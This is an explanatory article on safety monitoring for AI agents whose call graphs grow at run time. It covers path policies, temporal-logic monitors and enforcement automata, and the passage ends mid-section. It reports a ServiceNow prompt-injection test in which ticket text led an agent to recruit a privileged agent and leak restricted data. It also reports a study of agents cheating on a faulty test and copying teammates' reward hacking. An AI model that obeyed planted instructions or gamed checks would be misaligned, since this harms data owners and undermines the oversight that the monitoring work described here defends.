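# Checking the safety of agent call graphs that are assembled at run time

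## How agents build call graphs as they run, and what a path policy is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as searching a database, sending an email or handing part of the job to another agent. The call graph of a run records which agents, tools and services called or created which others. In conventional software, programmers fix most of the possible calls when they write the code. An agent's call graph is built only as the agent runs, so anyone enforcing a safety rule has to check it against a graph that is still growing.

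Many of the techniques for checking agent call graphs come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that compares what a running program does with a formal statement of what it should do. The field took its name from a 2001 workshop, and some of its early tools came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where researchers wanted safer spacecraft software. Researchers have only recently begun applying it to language-model agents.

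### One small run

A language model only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The program around the model, called a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Delegation can work the same way, with another agent supplying the result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model delegates by calling a tool named Agent. According to the company's documentation, the new sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take in at once) and a task message from the delegating model. It has its own set of tools and returns a summary. The files it read and the calls it made stay out of the delegating agent's context.

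Suppose a company asks an agent to look for faults in its payment service and to email a summary to an outside supplier. One possible run looks like this:

```
main agent
├─ read_file: payment settings
├─ creates reviewer
│   ├─ read_file: payment code
│   ├─ creates verifier 1   (suspected fault: missing login check)
│   │   └─ run_tests
│   └─ creates verifier 2   (suspected fault: wrong totals)
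│       └─ query_database: customer payments
└─ send_email: summary to supplier
```

Each line appears under the agent that made the call. The main agent's email may contain customer data, which verifier 2 read from the database and which was then passed up to the main agent through two summaries. No single agent both read the database and sent an email.

Nobody could have drawn this graph before the run, because the number of verifiers depended on what the reviewer found. It created two because it found two possible faults, and it might have created nine if it had found nine. Anthropic gives this pattern, in which a reviewer creates one verifier per finding, as a use for sub-agents that create their own sub-agents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and 20 running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. OpenClaw, another agent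 product, allows recursive delegation to depth five by default. Such caps limit a graph's depth or the number of agents running at once, but they don't fix its shape.

Claude Code also has dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a script that starts the agents. They were released in late May 2026, judging from Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026). The sample script in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* has one agent list the files in a folder, then starts one auditor for each file. A person who reads the script before it runs can't tell how many agents it will start, only that the limit is 1,000 per run. The script cannot read the clock or generate random numbers, so that a relaunched run can repeat the same calls. The variation therefore comes from the input and the agents' answers.

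An organisation could avoid part of the difficulty by forbidding delegation, and it would lose little on routine coding. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared single agents with agents that delegate to parallel sub-agents when building whole programs. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the pass rate on hidden tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. But the gain was larger on hard tasks, and banning sub-agents would not affect tool calls, whose number and order the model also decides as it runs.

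### What travels along a link

Some systems let an agent find a helper that nobody assigned to it. ServiceNow sells software for handling an organisation's internal requests, such as IT tickets, and its Now Assist agents can look for one another during a task. A component called the orchestrator searches the agents on the same team for the one best suited to the job. By default, agents that an organisation deploys to the same channel join one team and are discoverable.

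In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) covered a test of this feature by Aaron Costello, then head of software-service security research at the firm AppOmni. According to AppOmni, Costello set up a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and as that user he put instructions in the text of a ticket. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. The agent's job was to read and categorise tickets, but it followed the planted instructions and recruited a second agent that could create and change records. The contents of a restricted ticket ended up in a ticket that the low-privileged user could read. ServiceNow's protection against injected instructions was on throughout.

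The recruited agent had more powerful tools but did not need its own account with wider rights, because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, here the administrator. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. This was a researcher's test, not an attack on a customer, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such behaviour. Still, the case is clear because each permission in the chain was valid on its own. AppOmni recommends, among other measures, human supervision of powerful tools and smaller teams that separate weak agents from strong ones, though splitting teams also removes the link for legitimate requests.

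Agents can also copy each other's misbehavior without being told to misbehave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and a rule against bypassing the tests. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

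Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code six neighbours had written in the previous round, but not whether the check had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the rest in 2%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so exposure to cheating does not always make it spread.

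Checking each submission separately did not contain the effect. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always labeled "rejected". The kind of link also mattered. Agents that continued to a second problem in the same conversation cheated on it 70% of the time if they had been shown an accepted cheat with the first problem, and 32% of the time if the record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% versus 32%.

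These rates come from particular models and one kind of task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems and ran all the networks on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The study still shows that checking an agent in isolation can miss behaviour that appears once the agent reads what others have done.

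### Component policies and path policies

Most permissions today are component policies, which apply to one agent, tool or call regardless of what came before. For example, one policy might bar an agent from sending email, and another might make a tool reject messages that contain card numbers. A path policy allows or forbids an action based on the sequence of events that led to it. "No email to outsiders from a run in which any agent has read customer data" is a path policy, and it would have caught the email to the supplier.

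Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, fit both sorts into one function:

```
π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

Here A is the agent's identity and the organisation's records about it. P is the partial path, the steps the agent has completed so far, each with a type, an input and an output. A step may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent, which produces its own sub-path. The proposed next action is s, which has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have read which categories of data. The function returns the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require it to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

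Static permissions are the special case in which most of the inputs drop out:

```
π(A, P, s, Σ) = 0   if the type of s is on A's list of allowed actions
                1   otherwise
```

Neither P nor Σ appears on the right-hand side, so the answer doesn't depend on history. An agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the database. A line in the prompt telling the agent not to do so makes a bad path less likely but cannot stop one, so Kaptein and colleagues do not count it as a policy in this sense.

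A clear example is a financial firm that must keep its advisory side, which knows about pending deals, apart from its trading side. Each side has an agent, and the two agents are normally allowed to ask each other for help.

1. The advisory agent proposes to read a file on a pending deal. Its permissions cover this and Σ holds nothing against it, so the barrier policy returns 0. The agent reads the file, and the policy engine, the component that evaluates policies, records in Σ that this agent now holds deal-side data.
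2. The advisory agent proposes to ask the trading agent for its view of the same company. The static permission still returns 0, since delegation is on the list. The barrier policy finds the record in Σ, sees that the action involves the other side, and returns 1. An engine that enforces the policy blocks the request before the trading agent receives it.

Reversing the steps does not help, because the same rule would apply when an agent that already holds trading-side data tried to read the deal file. The case is harder if the advisory agent has a sub-agent read the file and receives only a summary, because the advisory agent's own path then shows a delegation but no read. Kaptein and colleagues hold that at least the barrier tags and the highest sensitivity level should pass back from the sub-agent to the agent that delegated, but they leave open what else should.

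The probabilities are the weaker part of the proposal. The engine combines the policies' scores into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which it treats as the chance that the action violates at least one policy. This assumes that violations are independent. Small scores also accumulate. If ten policies each return 0.1, v is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the engine may block an action to which every policy gave a low score. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this accumulation and say that nobody yet has the labelled runs needed to turn scores into real probabilities.

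The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It describes a reference implementation, a product from Kyvvu, where two of the authors work. The product treats the scores as degrees of severity, which hardly matters for many rules, since six of the paper's eight example policies return only 0 or 1. A more serious condition is that every action must pass through the engine. An agent that can run its own code might call a service directly, and the engine would not check that action against the policy.

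### Events, traces and four operators

The function does not specify how to write the condition on P, but runtime verification has terms for this. An event is one observable step of a run, such as a message, a tool call, a tool result or the creation of an agent. A monitor is a program that reads a run's events as they occur and reports whether a stated property holds. The trace is the record of events that the monitor reads. If the monitor's result can also stop or change an action before it takes effect, the monitor is doing enforcement.

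Researchers often state the property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Four of its operators can express much of what people want to say about agents.

| Operator | True at a given event if | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds at this event and at every later one | No agent deletes a backup, now or later |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds at this event or at some later one | The reviewer returns a report |
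| previously *p* | *p* held at some earlier event | A person has approved the email |
| *p* since *q* | *q* held at this event or an earlier one, and *p* has held at every event after that | No agent has read customer data since a person approved the email |

Usage varies: some authors reserve "previous" for the event immediately before and call the third operator "once".

A policy can combine operators. For example, "Always, if an agent sends an external email, then previously a person approved" applies a condition about the past to every event in the run. One of the example policies of Kaptein and colleagues has this form. For high-risk agents, it flags an external action if no human approval appears anywhere in P. It would not flag a run in which a person approves a harmless draft, an agent then reads the customer database, and the main agent sends a different email, because an approval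 did occur. Replacing "previously a person approved" with "no agent has read customer data since a person approved" closes this gap. To check the new condition, the monitor needs only one bit of memory, which it sets at each approval and clears at each read of customer data.

Both versions depend only on past events, so the monitor can check them when the agent proposes the email. An unfinished run cannot prove an "eventually" property false, because the reviewer's report may still arrive, however long the reviewer has been silent.

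### Sequence, tree and partial order

The definitions in the table assume that events form a single sequence. This is true for a single agent that takes one step at a time, and the path P of Kaptein and colleagues is such a sequence.

A single sequence of steps doesn't represent a run with sub-agents well. A log of the payment run in order of arrival would mix the steps of the two verifiers and, unless each entry names its caller, wouldn't show which agent was working for which. A tree keeps that information, since every call except the first has exactly one caller. It also supports rules about ancestry, such as "nothing that the reviewer created, at any depth, may send email". Claude Code shows nested sub-agents to its users as a tree.

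A tree of calls cannot represent a message between siblings. The members of an agent team in Claude Code, as Anthropic describes them, write to each other directly, and the agents in Vaid's networks read the code of six neighbours, none of which created them. The history of such a run is a partial order, meaning that some pairs of events may have no order. One event happens before another if the same agent did them in that order, if the first is sending a message and the second is receiving it, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. Creating an agent counts as sending it a message, and so does writing something that an agent later reads. In the ServiceNow test, the low-privileged user called no agent and so does not appear in the tree of calls, but the writing of the ticket happened before everything that went wrong.

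Events with no chain between them in either direction are concurrent. Suppose that in the payment run a person approves the email while verifier 2 is querying the database. Neither event happens before the other, so one log may list the approval first and another the query, depending on which record arrived first. The first log violates the rule that no agent has read customer data since the approval, and the second satisfies it, although both describe the same run.

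## What a monitor can decide before a run has ended

When an agent proposes its next action, a monitor has seen only part of the run, even if all the run's events are in one agreed order. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common temporal logic in runtime verification, does not directly fit this situation because its formulas are true or false of infinite traces. Infinite traces suit servers and controllers that ideally never stop, but a monitor needs a way to evaluate formulas on an unfinished trace.

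### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, keep the ordinary formulas of LTL but judge them on a finite trace *u*, with three possible verdicts:

```
satisfied   if every endless continuation of u makes the formula true
violated    if every endless continuation of u makes the formula false
undecided   otherwise
```

A monitor that follows this definition never changes a verdict of satisfied or violated, because adding events to *u* only removes possible continuations. It also reaches that verdict at the earliest event that determines it. A monitor limited to true and false would have to return one of them in undecided cases, and a later event could reverse it.

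The rule "no external send before a person approves" needs one more operator. The formula *p until q* is true if *q* holds now or at some later event, and *p* holds at every event before that one. The rule then becomes "no send until approval". Its monitor is an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads events:

| State | Verdict | Next state after an approval | Next state after a send | Next state after anything else |
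|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | undecided | approved | breached | waiting |
| approved | satisfied | approved | approved | approved |
| breached | violated | breached | breached | breached |

On two short runs it gives these verdicts:

```
Run 1:   read_file    query_database   approve     send_email
         undecided    undecided        satisfied   satisfied

Run 2:   read_file    send_email       approve
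         undecided    violated         violated
```

The late approval in run 2 changes nothing, because no continuation can undo the send.

Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same shape for C++ programs, in which no thread may start before the program has finished initialising. Their procedure builds the monitor automatically from the formula:

1. Translate the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton accepts an endless trace if it can pass through certain marked states infinitely often while reading it.
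2. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept some endless trace. A finite trace that leads to one of these states has at least one suitable continuation.
3. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state, and run them side by side.
4. Report a violation if the formula's automaton has no suitable continuation left, and satisfaction if the negation's automaton has none left. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.
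5. Merge states that always lead to the same verdicts.

For the C++ rule, the combined machine has four states before the merging and three after it.

The translation in step 1 and the conversion in step 3 can each increase the size exponentially, so a formula of length *n* may need a monitor with about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For some formulas, no deterministic automaton is much smaller. Rules that people write are usually far from this worst case. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of common specification patterns. For 54 of them, the number of states was comparable to the length of the formula. For the other 43, the monitor had a single state whose verdict was "undecided".

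### Which properties can get a verdict

The rule "the main agent checks in with a person infinitely often" produces such a one-state monitor. No finite trace can prove the rule true or false, because after any trace the agent might check in regularly from then on, which would satisfy the rule, or never again, which would violate it.

Some definitions make it possible to sort rules by the verdicts they allow. Let *L* be the set of endless traces that satisfy a property, and *u* a finite trace:

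```
u is a bad prefix     if no endless continuation of u is in L
u is a good prefix    if every endless continuation of u is in L
u is an ugly prefix   if no finite continuation of u is good or bad

safety property:       every endless trace outside L has a bad prefix
co-safety property:    every endless trace in L has a good prefix
monitorable property:  no finite trace is an ugly prefix
```

A monitor can thus detect every violation of a safety property, and every satisfaction of a co-safety property, after finitely many steps. The approval rule, "no send until approval", is co-safety but not safety. As LTL defines it, the rule requires that the approval eventually comes, so a run with neither a send nor an approval violates it, although no finite part of the run proves this. Most companies would prefer a weaker rule that also accepts such a run. The weaker rule is safety but not co-safety.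 Both rules have the same three-state monitor, and they differ only on runs in which it stays undecided forever.

All safety properties are monitorable, and Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a short proof. Take any finite trace. If every continuation satisfies the property, the trace is already a good prefix. If some continuation violates it, that continuation has a bad prefix, by the definition of safety, so a verdict is within reach. The same argument with the roles of good and bad exchanged covers co-safety properties. But some monitorable properties belong to neither class, as the third of these rules shows:

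| Rule | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent ever deletes a backup | yes | no | yes |
| A person eventually approves | no | yes | yes |
| A person eventually reviews the run, or every action in it is read-only | no | no | yes |
| The main agent checks in infinitely often | no | no | no |

The rule about review is monitorable because a review satisfies it, whenever the review happens. However, its monitor can never report a violation. If an agent changes a file before anyone has reviewed the run, the verdict stays undecided because a review may still follow.

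A rule can also be monitorable because of a part that has little to do with its purpose. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, point out that a single forbidden sequence of events is enough to make any property monitorable. For example, the rule "The main agent checks in infinitely often, and no agent ever deletes a backup" is monitorable because a deletion at any time would violate the rule permanently. The monitor for this rule still gives no information about the check-ins.

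Researchers do not agree on what "monitorable" should mean. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) orders the definitions by what a monitor guarantees. A weak definition requires a verdict on at least one possible run. The definition used here requires that a verdict stay possible throughout every run. A stronger one requires the monitor to report every violation. Anyone who wants to stop harmful actions needs this last guarantee, which a monitor can provide only for safety properties.

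*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to check a hierarchy of these classes. The hierarchy includes a class between the extremes, the obligation properties, which people can build by combining safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or". All obligation properties are monitorable, so someone who combines a few simple rules in this way does not need to test whether the result is monitorable.

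For an arbitrary rule, the test can require a lot of computation. If the rule is a Büchi automaton, deciding whether it is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the automaton and is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. For an LTL formula, Diekert and colleagues could show only that the problem is at least this hard and that exponential memory is enough. Bauer (2010) had presented a proof in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* that polynomial memory suffices for formulas too, but Diekert and colleagues treated the question as open, and Bollig gives their wider bounds. In practice, an organisation would run the test once for each rule, before any agent starts, and most rules are short.

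### Using a monitor for part of a rule

Many tools reject rules that are not monitorable. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that this is too strict. One of their formulas has a natural counterpart for agents, which requires a run either to start in supervised mode and eventually get a person's sign-off, or to start in autonomous mode and check in infinitely often. A run that starts in supervised mode satisfies the rule once the person signs off. If a run starts in neither mode, the monitor reports a violation at once. Only a run that starts in autonomous mode can never get a verdict.

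Ferrando and Cardoso's monitor shuts down when it detects that it can no longer reach a verdict. They are interested in robots with little spare computing power, such as a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. For a company that runs agents, notice of the shutdown may be more useful, because someone then knows that nothing is checking the rule any more.

*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) generalizes this idea. For any property, the paper takes the smallest safety property that contains it and the largest co-safety property inside it. The safety property has the same bad prefixes as the original, and the co-safety property has the same good prefixes, so running monitors for both loses no verdicts that a monitor for the original could give. For the combined rule about check-ins and backups, the smallest safety property is "no agent ever deletes a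 backup". A monitor can catch violations of that part of the rule, but people must ensure the rest in some other way.

A monitor can also give provisional answers. Bauer and colleagues proposed a version of LTL that labels an undecided formula presumably true or presumably false, according to the value it would have if the run stopped now. Amjad and colleagues show the weakness of this with a light that flashes on and off forever. Whether "the light is on infinitely often" is presumably true depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation. For agents, a provisional answer can still be a reasonable progress report, for example that two delegated tasks are open, but it would be a poor reason to block an action.

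### From detecting to stopping

A monitor that only reports a violation does not stop the email from being sent. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) analyses mechanisms that watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider's security automaton checks each action before it takes effect, and terminates the program if the current state has no transition for that action. Deleting the "breached" state from the approval monitor turns it into a security automaton. A send then has no transition from the "waiting" state, so the run ends before the email is sent.

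Schneider showed that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The automaton's decisions depend only on the run so far, and it allows an infinite run if it allows every finite prefix of that run. Any run it rejects must therefore have a finite prefix at which it halts the run, whatever might have come next, and this is the definition of a safety property. The automaton lets a run continue while the verdict is undecided, which is harmless for a safety property because the violation has not yet happened.

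Halting is a crude response for a run with many agents, because one forbidden email would end the work of all of them. *Edit Automata* (Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can instead suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program did not take. The resulting run must obey the policy, and a run that already obeyed it must still have the same effect.

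With both powers, a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose that after each change to a customer record, an agent must write an audit entry before it makes another change. After making a change, the agent can still comply, so a security automaton lets it continue, but the agent may never write the entry. An edit automaton instead holds the change back until the agent writes the entry, then carries out the change followed by the entry. If the agent never writes the entry, the change never takes effect.

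Holding back a tool call works less well with language models than with the abstract programs in the theory. An agent usually reads the result of one call before it chooses the next, so the monitor has to return a substitute result. An accurate message such as "pending, audit entry required" would probably work for a change to a record, but it would not work for a database query whose results the agent needs to write the audit entry.

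David Basin and colleagues' 2013 paper *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* separates actions that a monitor can prevent, such as sending an email, from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. "A person answers every request for help within an hour" is a safety property, because a violation is certain once an hour passes without an answer, but no monitor can enforce it by blocking the agents' actions.

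### Rules about the past

Past-time formulas refer only to the present event and earlier ones, so each has a definite value at every event and avoids the undecided verdict. Putting "always" in front of a past-time formula gives a safety property, because the first event at which the formula is false is a violation that no later event can undo. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, 1990) showed that every safety property LTL can express can be written in this form.

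The monitor does not have to reread the trace. It stores the value of each temporal part of the formula and updates it at every event. For *p since q*, the update is:

```
value now  =  q holds now,  or  (p holds now  and  value at the previous event)
```

In the earlier email rule about customer data read since an approval, *q* is "a person approves" and *p* is "no agent reads customer data":

| Event | *p* | *q* | Value of *p since q* | Decision |
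|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | true | true | true | |
| query_database | false | false | false | |
| send_email | true | false | false | refuse |
| approve | true | true | true | |
| send_email | true | false | true | allow |

The work per event grows only linearly with the length of the formula, so checking rules like this doesn't require the doubly exponential automaton.

Past-time rules cannot require that something happen in the future, so they cannot express "every delegated task is eventually closed," a rule that a company might well want. A monitor cannot decide this rule during a run, because an open task may still close, and an agent that has closed every task may delegate another and abandon it. Amjad and colleagues prove that no finite trace gives a verdict on the equivalent rule for requests and acknowledgements.

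Most agent runs end, unlike the traces of LTL, so the rule can treat finishing the run as an event and become "the main agent does not finish while a delegated task is open". This is a past-time condition on the finishing event, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing to let the main agent finish. The monitor cannot make any agent do the work, so a stuck task would keep the run open until someone intervened. The other common solution is to set a deadline, which metric temporal logics support by adding time limits to the operators.

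### Agents that do not exist yet

To apply the rule about finishing, the monitor has to know which task is still open. If two agents each receive a task and one task closes, the monitor must record which one closed, not just that a delegation and a closure have both happened. LTL has no good way to tell the two tasks apart because its basic statements form a fixed list. An author can include "verifier 1 reads customer data" only by knowing in advance that there will be a verifier 1.

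First-order temporal logic has variables and quantifiers such as "for every", so a rule can cover agents created after it was written. An example is "always, for every agent *x* that reads customer data, *x* never sends an external email afterwards".

*From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) studies a logic of this kind, which its authors had developed to monitor Android apps. One rule lets an app send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts. When a message appears in the trace, the monitor takes the recipient's number from it and looks it up in the contacts. The quantifiers range only over items in the current event, so the monitor never has to try every possible phone number. This also limits which rules can be expressed. For agents, a rule can cover every agent that acts, but "every agent that has not reported" would need another formulation,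 because a silent agent produces no event.

Bauer and colleagues compared two questions that a monitor might answer:

| Question about a finite trace | LTL | First-order version |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula true if the trace is taken as complete? | fast, roughly formula length times trace length | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the trace a good or a bad prefix? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. To classify a trace as a bad prefix, the monitor must establish that no possible future satisfies what the formula still requires. Bauer and colleagues proved that formulas in their logic can encode Post's correspondence problem, which gives a set of tiles, each with one string on top and another below, and asks whether copies of them can be lined up so that both rows read the same. No algorithm can determine for every set of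 tiles whether a solution exists, so none can determine for every formula whether a satisfying future exists.

No monitor can accept every first-order temporal policy and always report a violation as soon as it becomes inevitable. Suppose one rule requires an independent agent to review each deployment eventually, but other rules, through a long chain of conditions, disqualify every agent that could do so. Once an agent deploys something, the run is bound to break a rule. A monitor may detect this conflict in a particular case, but no monitor can detect every conflict of this kind.

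Bauer and colleagues therefore built a monitor that is sound but incomplete. Its verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are always right, but it may stay undecided after the outcome has become certain. When an event contains an item that a quantified rule covers, the monitor starts a smaller automaton for that item.

The result limits the monitoring of past-time rules much less. When an agent proposes an email, the monitor only has to check whether sending it after these events would break the condition. The trace is finite and names finitely many agents, so the monitor can do this as long as it can compute the basic conditions, such as whether a number is in the contacts. However, this check gives no warning that the run is heading for a state in which the rules forbid every useful next step.

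Memory is the more practical limit. Bauer and colleagues tested each formula on five random traces of 100 events. In the clearest case, their monitor stayed about the same size, while an older method that rewrites the formula after every event kept accumulating redundant conditions. But they also found formulas for which every possible monitor must grow. "No agent uses the same approval code twice" is a simple example, because the monitor has to store every used code to detect a repeat.

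A cap on the number of agents limits the memory a monitor needs for some rules. With at most 1,000 agents in a run, as in Claude Code's workflows, a monitor for "no agent sends an external email after reading customer data" needs at most 1,000 bits, one for each agent. Email addresses, file names and task numbers usually have no such cap, so tools for first-order rules accept only formulas whose intermediate results stay finite. MonPoly, which checks metric first-order temporal logic, is one such tool. Even with unlimited memory, a monitor for first-order temporal logic cannot check some rules, because the logic cannot in general define whether a chain of links of any length connects one agent to another.

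## Web services whose partners are chosen at run time

The first researchers to work on this problem at length studied web services, which are programs that other programs call over the internet through a published interface. In the 2000s, companies began to build applications from services that other organisations ran and could change without notice. In *Smart Monitors for Composed Services*, Baresi, Ghezzi and Guinea (2004) imagined applications that would select their services during execution. Because services could appear and disappear unpredictably, nobody could test the finished combination in advance.

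### A fixed workflow with replaceable partners

Much of this research used the Business Process Execution Language (BPEL), an XML-based language for workflows over remote services. The standard, OASIS's *Web Services Business Process Execution Language Version 2.0* (2007), defines a process by its interactions with partners and the logic that coordinates them. A central engine runs the process. It can call a service, wait for a message or set a variable, and the language has loops, branches and parallel sections. Baresi and Ghezzi's group at the Politecnico di Milano often used an example called TeleAssistance, which looks after patients remotely. In simplified form:

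```
repeat:
    wait for one of
        patient's data  →  send it to the lab
                           if the lab advises an alarm: send "mild" alarm to first-aid squad
        panic button    →  send "high" alarm to first-aid squad
```

The process refers to the lab through a partner link, which fixes the interface but not the address. According to Oracle's *Using the BPEL Designer and Service Engine*, one partner link can serve several services with the same interface, and the process can discover the address while it runs. In a hospital example from Baresi and Guinea's *Self-supervising BPEL Processes*, a process sends scans to a remote centre for analysis. A message can give the process the address of a different centre to use from then on.

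A BPEL designer therefore decides which steps can follow which, but not which services will carry them out. With an agent, both are decided only at run time.

### Checking each call

The Milan group's early monitors used pre-conditions, which must hold before a call, and post-conditions, which must hold after it. Web services rarely came with such contracts, so the client wrote down what it expected of the services.

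The group's tool Dynamo checks these conditions by placing a proxy, the monitoring manager, between the process and its partners. Baresi and Guinea, in *Towards Dynamic Monitoring of WS-BPEL Processes*, describe how it works:

1. Before deployment, a preprocessor replaces each call that has a rule with a call to the manager.
2. The manager checks any pre-condition. If it fails, the manager doesn't call the service.
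3. Otherwise the manager calls the service and checks any post-condition on the answer.
4. The manager returns either the answer or an error, which can stop the process.

Dynamo can enforce a pre-condition, but it detects a failed post-condition too late to prevent the effects of the call. The process can still avoid using the result. Baresi and Guinea compare Dynamo with a framework by Mahbub and Spanoudakis that analyses events in parallel with the process. The framework slows the process less but takes longer to find errors.

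Users can adjust the amount of checking during a run. Each rule has a priority from 1 to 5, and the manager skips rules whose priority is below the level set for the process. Baresi and Guinea's *Dynamo* demonstrates this with a pizza delivery service that looks up a customer's coordinates and fetches a map for the delivery person's small screen. A rule of priority 4 limits the map to 80 by 60 pixels, and a rule of priority 2 checks the format of the coordinates. At level 4 the process fails and the cause is unclear. When the user lowers the level to 2 and runs it again, the manager reports that the coordinates are malformed.

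A rule can also exempt certified providers. This makes sense for a provider that behaves consistently but would be risky for an agent, because the text an agent reads can change its behaviour from one request to the next. In the ServiceNow test, the organisation's own agents leaked the ticket.

Nearly all of these rules are component policies, since each applies to one call and its answer. Baresi and Guinea left rules about histories for future work.

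### Assume and check

*Validation of Web Service Compositions* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2007) introduced ALBERT (Assertion Language for BPEL Process Interactions), a temporal language for such rules. ALBERT adds time limits and counts to the usual temporal operators. For example, *Within(p, K)* is true if *p* holds at some point in the next *K* units of time, and *count(p, K)* is how many of the states recorded in the last *K* units satisfied *p*.

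ALBERT states both what the process assumes about its partners and what it promises its own clients. Slides on the method, *From requirements to specification and (continuous) verification*, give rules for TeleAssistance that fit together like this:

```
Workflow:     every press of the panic button sends a "high" alarm to the squad
Assumption:   if the squad gets three high alarms for a patient within a week,
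              it confirms within a day that the patient is in hospital
Promise:      if a patient presses the button three times within a week,
              the patient is in hospital within a day
```

The promise follows from the workflow and the assumption, provided the alarms go out at once. Before deployment, a model checker tests whether the promises follow by exploring every state that a model of the workflow can reach. During the run, a monitor checks the assumptions. If the squad does not confirm a hospitalisation in time, the operator can see that the squad, not the workflow, is at fault. The operator can also replace the squad without repeating the proof, because the proof used only the assumption.

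Another assumption is that the lab replies within an hour of receiving a patient's data. With time in minutes, the ALBERT formula is:

```
onEvent(invoke_AnalyzeData)  →  Within(onEvent(receive_AnalyzeData), 60)
```

ALBERT puts an implicit "always" in front of every formula, so this one applies to each request. A run might go as follows:

| Minute | Event | Deadline for a reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
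| 0 | process sends data to the lab | 60 | undecided |
| 40 | lab replies | none | undecided |
| 100 | process sends data to the lab | 160 | undecided |
| 130 | patient presses the panic button | 160 | undecided |
| 165 | patient presses the panic button | missed | violated |
| 170 | lab replies | missed | violated |

The reply at minute 40 satisfies the rule for the first request, but the rule can still be violated if a later request goes unanswered. The violation is certain after minute 160, but ALBERT evaluates formulas only at states of the process, and a new state arises only when an activity or event occurs. A monitor that followed this definition literally would detect the missed deadline at minute 165, and in a process with little activity it might detect it much later, so a practical monitor would need a timer.

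ALBERT treats the time after a process stops as an endless sequence of states in which nothing is true, so a request that is still open when the process stops counts as a violation.

### Limiting the copies of a monitor

*Keep It Small, Keep It Real*, by Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, evaluates such formulas with alternating automata, which can split into several copies that must all succeed. For the lab rule, one copy keeps checking for requests, and each request creates another copy that waits for the reply. The automaton has only about one state for each temporal operator in the formula, and can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent Büchi automaton.

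The drawback is the number of copies. A direct implementation starts a new thread for each one, and a formula with *p until q* can create copies without limit if *q* never comes. Baresi and colleagues reduced the number by finding copies that do the same work:

| Operator | Direct version | Improved, log violations and continue | Improved, stop at the first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p until q* | no limit | 1 | 1 |
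| *Within(p, K)* | one for each state in a period of length *K* | same | 1 |

A copy for *p until q* checks that *p* still holds and waits for *q*. A copy created later would do the same, so the monitor doesn't need it. Copies for *Within* have different deadlines. Suppose the process sends data at minutes 0 and 30, and the first reply comes at minute 75. The request at minute 0 has missed its deadline of minute 60, but the one at minute 30 is still within its deadline, so a monitor that logs every violation needs both copies. A monitor that stops the process at the first violation stops it at minute 60 and never needs the second copy.

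In a test with a loop of 100 iterations, the direct version ran out of memory on a formula with five "until" parts. The improved version handled all the formulas tested, which had up to ten such parts.

The lab rule also doesn't link a reply to a particular request. One reply at minute 50 would satisfy it for the requests at both minute 0 and minute 30, even if the lab had analysed only one set of data. ALBERT's quantifiers can express this link when the messages carry an identifier, such as the patient's number in the hospitalisation rule.

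### One run or all of them

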